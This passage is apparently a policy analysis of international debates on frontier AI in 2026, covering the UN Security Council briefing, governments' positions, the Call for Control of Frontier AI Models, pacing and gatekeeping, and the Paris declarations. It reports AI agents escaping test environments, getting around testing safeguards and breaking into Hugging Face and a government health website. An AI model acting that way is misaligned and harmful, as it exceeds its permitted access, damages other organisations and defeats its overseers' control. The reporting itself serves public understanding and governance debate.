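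Small groups can't reliably bind these states either. The Hiroshima code and the company promises from Seoul and New Delhi are voluntary. The 22 countries that called for a new AI institution in September have no power over American or Chinese firms unless those firms want something from them, such as access to their markets. So far, binding rules have come mainly from domestic law in places like California and the EU.

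Small groups also tend to deal with their own members' problems. Two superpowers might agree to warn each other about an escaped AI agent without warning Nigeria, and neither has much reason to check whether safeguards work in Yoruba. Groups can invite outsiders, as France did when it brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into AI talks among advanced economies in 2026. But the hosts can stop inviting them, whereas every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly by right.

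The two approaches could therefore divide the work. Agreements among the few states with frontier developers are the more realistic way to restrain those developers. Universal bodies are better suited to sharing evidence, spreading testing skills and getting warnings to everyone. The UN's climate panel gives some reason for hope. It finished its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later, though emissions kept rising.

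The incident reporting that Guterres wants would be a good first test. It would cost little compared with a fund or a treaty, and it would help countries that will never train a frontier model. It would need American cooperation, because many of the reports would come from American companies. The reports that California already requires, for example, do not have to be shared with any foreign government.

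## The UN debates of September 2026 on frontier AI

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* dates the intrusion to June and reports that the agent reached non-public files. In July, other OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

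Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, and no public estimate of the damage comes near a billion dollars, so they would not count as catastrophes under California's law. They still led the UN Security Council, whose resolutions can be binding, to discuss loss of control over AI.

### The Security Council briefing

The Council met on the day of Albanese's disclosure. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

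Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but pointed out that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition prevents them from slowing down.

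Two of the company heads he was criticising, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke at the same meeting. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both asked governments for safeguards and warned against letting one company or country hold all the power of AI. Amodei also wanted states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, and to find ways to verify what models can do.

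The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, opposed both a pause and any new global structure. As a permanent member, the United States can veto a Council resolution, so binding rules from the Council are very unlikely while it holds this view.

Among the elected members, Liberia came closest to sharing the companies' sense of urgency. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe" (Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*). The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, was more concerned about who writes the rules. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*).

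### What governments asked for

AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate, the yearly round of statements by national leaders. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects extracts from eleven governments' official statements. The table groups most of these governments by their main demand. It also includes Kenya and Singapore because their leaders signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September.

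| Government | Main position in September 2026 | Signed the Call by 21 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Singapore | Controls on frontier AI | Yes |
| South Africa | Controls, with an African role in writing the rules | Yes |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Yes |
| Pakistan | Open to pacing, if it does not become gatekeeping | No |
| DR Congo, Barbados, Bangladesh | A say in the rules and wider access to AI | No |
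| India | Each country's freedom to develop its own AI | No |
| Nigeria | Rejection of a fear-led approach | No |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm | No |

South Africa shows how much these groups overlap. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call, and three days later his foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake" in shaping the rules. Lamola linked this to the continent's minerals, which he wants African countries to process at home. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, likewise linked AI infrastructure to cobalt.

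Minerals are another source of influence, beyond the four that Abungu and his co-authors list. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, so its government can affect the price. But manufacturers use cobalt mainly in batteries, so Congo has less power over AI than over electric cars, and manufacturers can switch to batteries without cobalt.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. A donor could meet much of that request without giving Bangladesh any say in the rules. Mia Mottley of Barbados argued more generally that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her argument would still apply if Barbados had all the computing power it wanted.

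President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention. A convention would give small states a formal part in the drafting, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Governments can also spend a long time in talks before negotiations begin, as they have on autonomous weapons.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and ways of using them. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Russia's delegate had told the Council that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. Jaishankar's position sounds similar, but he was speaking for a country that had just lost access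 to Claude Mythos and wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. He was not necessarily rejecting safety rules, since his colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw called for an AI law a month later.

Among the African governments in the collection, Nigeria rejected fear of AI most strongly. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." In the same speech, he accepted that AI could be used to wage war, but also cited its possible benefits for health care, schools and farms. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, so it has at least formally accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

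President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation itself. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. Limited liability in Argentina could affect other countries. If an agent run from Buenos Aires damaged a bank in Bridgetown, the bank might have a much smaller claim, which is close to the opposite of what Mottley wants.

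The leaders of South Korea and Japan, which can test models on their own, spoke about other subjects. President Lee Jae Myung proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process. Neither country was on the Call's first list.

Of the eleven extracts, only Pakistan's deals directly with slowing frontier AI. The extracts are short passages from long speeches, so this is weak evidence that the other ten governments have no view on it. They do suggest that loss of control had not displaced these governments' older concerns about access and influence, even in the week the Security Council discussed it. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize raised both kinds of concern, warning that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems" and leave developing countries dependent on foreign technology and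 rules.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call is about a page long. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its official text, in which the leaders refer to AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
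- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first demand is less strict than "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders address it to companies and do not commit to passing laws that would require the tests. The Call is also not binding.

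The third, a capability threshold, is the most original. It describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in power-grid software without help, whereas California's threshold describes how bad an outcome would have to be, in deaths or dollars. States could therefore meet before anyone was hurt, which would partly avoid the problem of waiting for evidence until it is too late. They would also avoid arguing about whether a billion dollars means the same in Monrovia as in San Francisco. But the leaders name no thresholds, and measuring capabilities requires access to the models, which at present is mostly limited to the developers and a few institutes in rich countries.

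The regional clause in the second demand is meant to address this. With trained evaluators, Kenya could check a developer's claims itself instead of relying on Washington or London. The clause covers only the means of judging AI. It offers no models, chips or technology transfer, so it only partly meets Bangladesh's demand. The leaders say elsewhere in the text that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they do not explain how to prevent that.

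Press reports disagree about who signed, and some include France. The official list, in the version of 21 September 2026, does not. It has 22 names, which represent 20 states and the European Commission because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Seven of the states are non-Western, if one counts Türkiye:

- Kenya and South Africa;
- Singapore and Kazakhstan;
- Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye.

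None of the twenty is in Latin America or South Asia. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, the five most populous developing countries apart from China, are all absent. Together they have about 2.4 billion people.

Their absence doesn't prove that they oppose the Call. France and Britain were not on the list either, yet both argued for international safety rules in the Council two days later. The Call also remained open, so other leaders may have joined since. But it can't be described as the position of the Global South, or even of Africa, because two African presidents signed it while Nigeria's government spoke of paranoia the same week.

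### The debate of September 2025

The worry about who controls AI predated the summer's incidents. The Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, with President Lee of South Korea in the chair.

That debate covered a wider range of topics than the 2026 briefing and dealt largely with war. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned about cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technological power.

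Somalia, then a member of the Council, warned of "digital colonialism", a charge some African scholars make about foreign ownership of data and systems. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. India's delegate wanted governance to promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*).

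By September 2026, the danger under discussion had shifted from weapons that armies choose to use to AI agents that their own developers fail to control. The complaint about monopoly had changed much less, but it had become more pointed because scientists and some company heads were now asking for frontier AI development to slow down, and someone would have to enforce a slowdown.

### Would slowing down lock latecomers out?

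Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government takes the calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". By gatekeeping he meant a few countries or companies using the slowdown to control who gets the technology. Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, repeated the point in the Council on 24 November, saying that measures taken in the name of security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish-language report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

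Whether he is right to worry depends on who slows down. Suppose leading developers are 20 points ahead of latecomers on some capability scale and gain 12 points a year, while latecomers gain 8. The figures in the table are invented.

| What happens over two years | Leaders gain | Latecomers gain | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 24 | 16 | 28 |
| Only the leaders slow, by half | 12 | 16 | 16 |
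| Everyone slows by half | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Leaders continue in private and latecomers lose access | 24 | 4 | 40 |

A limit on the leaders alone would therefore help latecomers catch up. Pakistan should fear the last case, which isn't really pacing because the frontier keeps advancing in private. The arithmetic leaves out an important effect, which is that a slower frontier would probably slow latecomers somewhat too, because they learn from the leaders' published research and models.

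The cost of complying with rules could also entrench the leading AI companies. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue, while a laboratory with a $40 million budget spends half its budget. California avoids most of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. If every developer needed an international licence, whatever the size of its models, smaller developers would still bear a proportionally larger cost.

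Most developing countries, however, have no frontier developer to protect. They use AI that others build, and their main question is whether they can protect themselves from it. A delay could help them more than anyone. For example, if a model finds serious flaws in banking software, banks in a rich country might fix them in three months, while banks in a poor one might take a year. If criminals get a similar model after six months, the poor country's banks are exposed for another six. If pacing delays the criminals' model to fourteen months, banks in both countries can fix the flaws in time.

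This works only if the poor country's engineers can find the flaws during the delay, and they may need the restricted model to do so. India's agencies lost access to one such model, Claude Mythos. A slowdown that kept defensive tools from latecomers would give them time to look for flaws but few tools for finding them.

The Hugging Face attack shows the same problem inside the West. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. If American restrictions hinder defenders, more of them will turn to Chinese suppliers. China's ambassador told the Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and Pakistan supports a China-led initiative on AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological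 exclusion* (2026). A slowdown that covered only American companies might therefore shift customers to Chinese suppliers without reducing the danger much.

Pakistan's suspicion has a precedent in nuclear arms control. At the Council, the French foreign minister compared AI to the atom and called for similar regulation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other parties agreed not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India and Pakistan never joined, and Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. A government with that history will probably scrutinize any agreement that lets the leading AI states keep the capabilities they already have.

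But the treaty also partly supports the other side. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and today nine do. Countries without the weapons have also benefited from this limited spread, even though the bargain is unequal. The treaty is a weaker precedent for AI because anyone can copy a published model, while uranium is hard to enrich and fairly easy to count.

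Delay also has an economic cost. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years. If the gain arrived evenly, a one-year delay would leave output about 0.4 percent lower than it would otherwise be. That is a real loss for poor countries, though the region's economy shrank by several times as much during the pandemic in 2020. Much of the gain would probably come from using existing models, which pacing would not prevent.

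Pacing is thus more likely to protect latecomers if it limits the leaders' private development as well as their public releases, exempts small developers, and gives defenders everywhere early access to protective tools. Latecomers would also need a vote on when the limits end, or the leading states could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) has published a more ambitious blueprint, by Bengio and several research institutes, for countries to pool computing power, data and talent. This would create another builder of advanced AI, which could reduce dependence but make it harder to slow everyone down.

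Refusing to slow down would not preserve access either. The American government opposes pacing, yet it cut off access to Mythos.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in most detail. Its signatories include companies, unlike those of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the seven companies that took part.

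The Paris text lists the familiar Western dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks, help qualified outside experts test their models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to strengthen warnings about serious incidents and to put the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository.

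The repository could help a country that has no testers of its own. But a company would call test results sensitive if they showed how to get a model's help with a weapon by asking in Kiswahili, so a ministry in Nairobi might learn the least about the most serious dangers.

Policymakers also agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This is the promise most relevant to Barbados and to the petitioners who have spent years arguing with Meta over whether a Kenyan court can hear their case. How much it helps Barbados will depend largely on what counts as "large-scale" in a country that small.

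Libnanews notes that the French announcement set no timetable and no penalties. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Bahrain is non-Western. The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain attended, as did the American treasury secretary, but none of their countries is among the six. Takaichi stressed afterwards that states may take different approaches to overseeing models. The leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, which had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, did not attend. It is unclear whether they declined or Macron did not invite them.

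A different declaration from Paris that month, the Children First Declaration, attracted more developing countries. South Africa, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were among its dozens of signatories, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*. Macron said they agreed that no AI system should reach children without testing, assessment and authorisation. Prior authorisation is stricter than anything in the Call for Control, although the signatories aim for results only by 2045. Governments that hesitate to control frontier AI may accept strong controls when the victims are easy to picture.

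### What the public thinks

Diplomats may not share their citizens' priorities. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, as were about half in Brazil. The answers therefore do not differ consistently between Western and other countries. South Korea had the lowest share, 16 percent, although it has one of the strictest AI laws, which suggests that public worry does not explain very well which governments regulate AI.

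Pew's results on trust are more relevant to gatekeeping. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 53 percent trusted the EU, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. In India, 89 percent trusted their own government, so Jaishankar's insistence on national choice would probably be popular there. A slowdown run only by Washington and Beijing would start with little public trust elsewhere.

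Pew did not ask about loss of control or about slowing AI down, and it ran the survey more than a year before the agents' break-ins. Many respondents also knew little about AI. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States.
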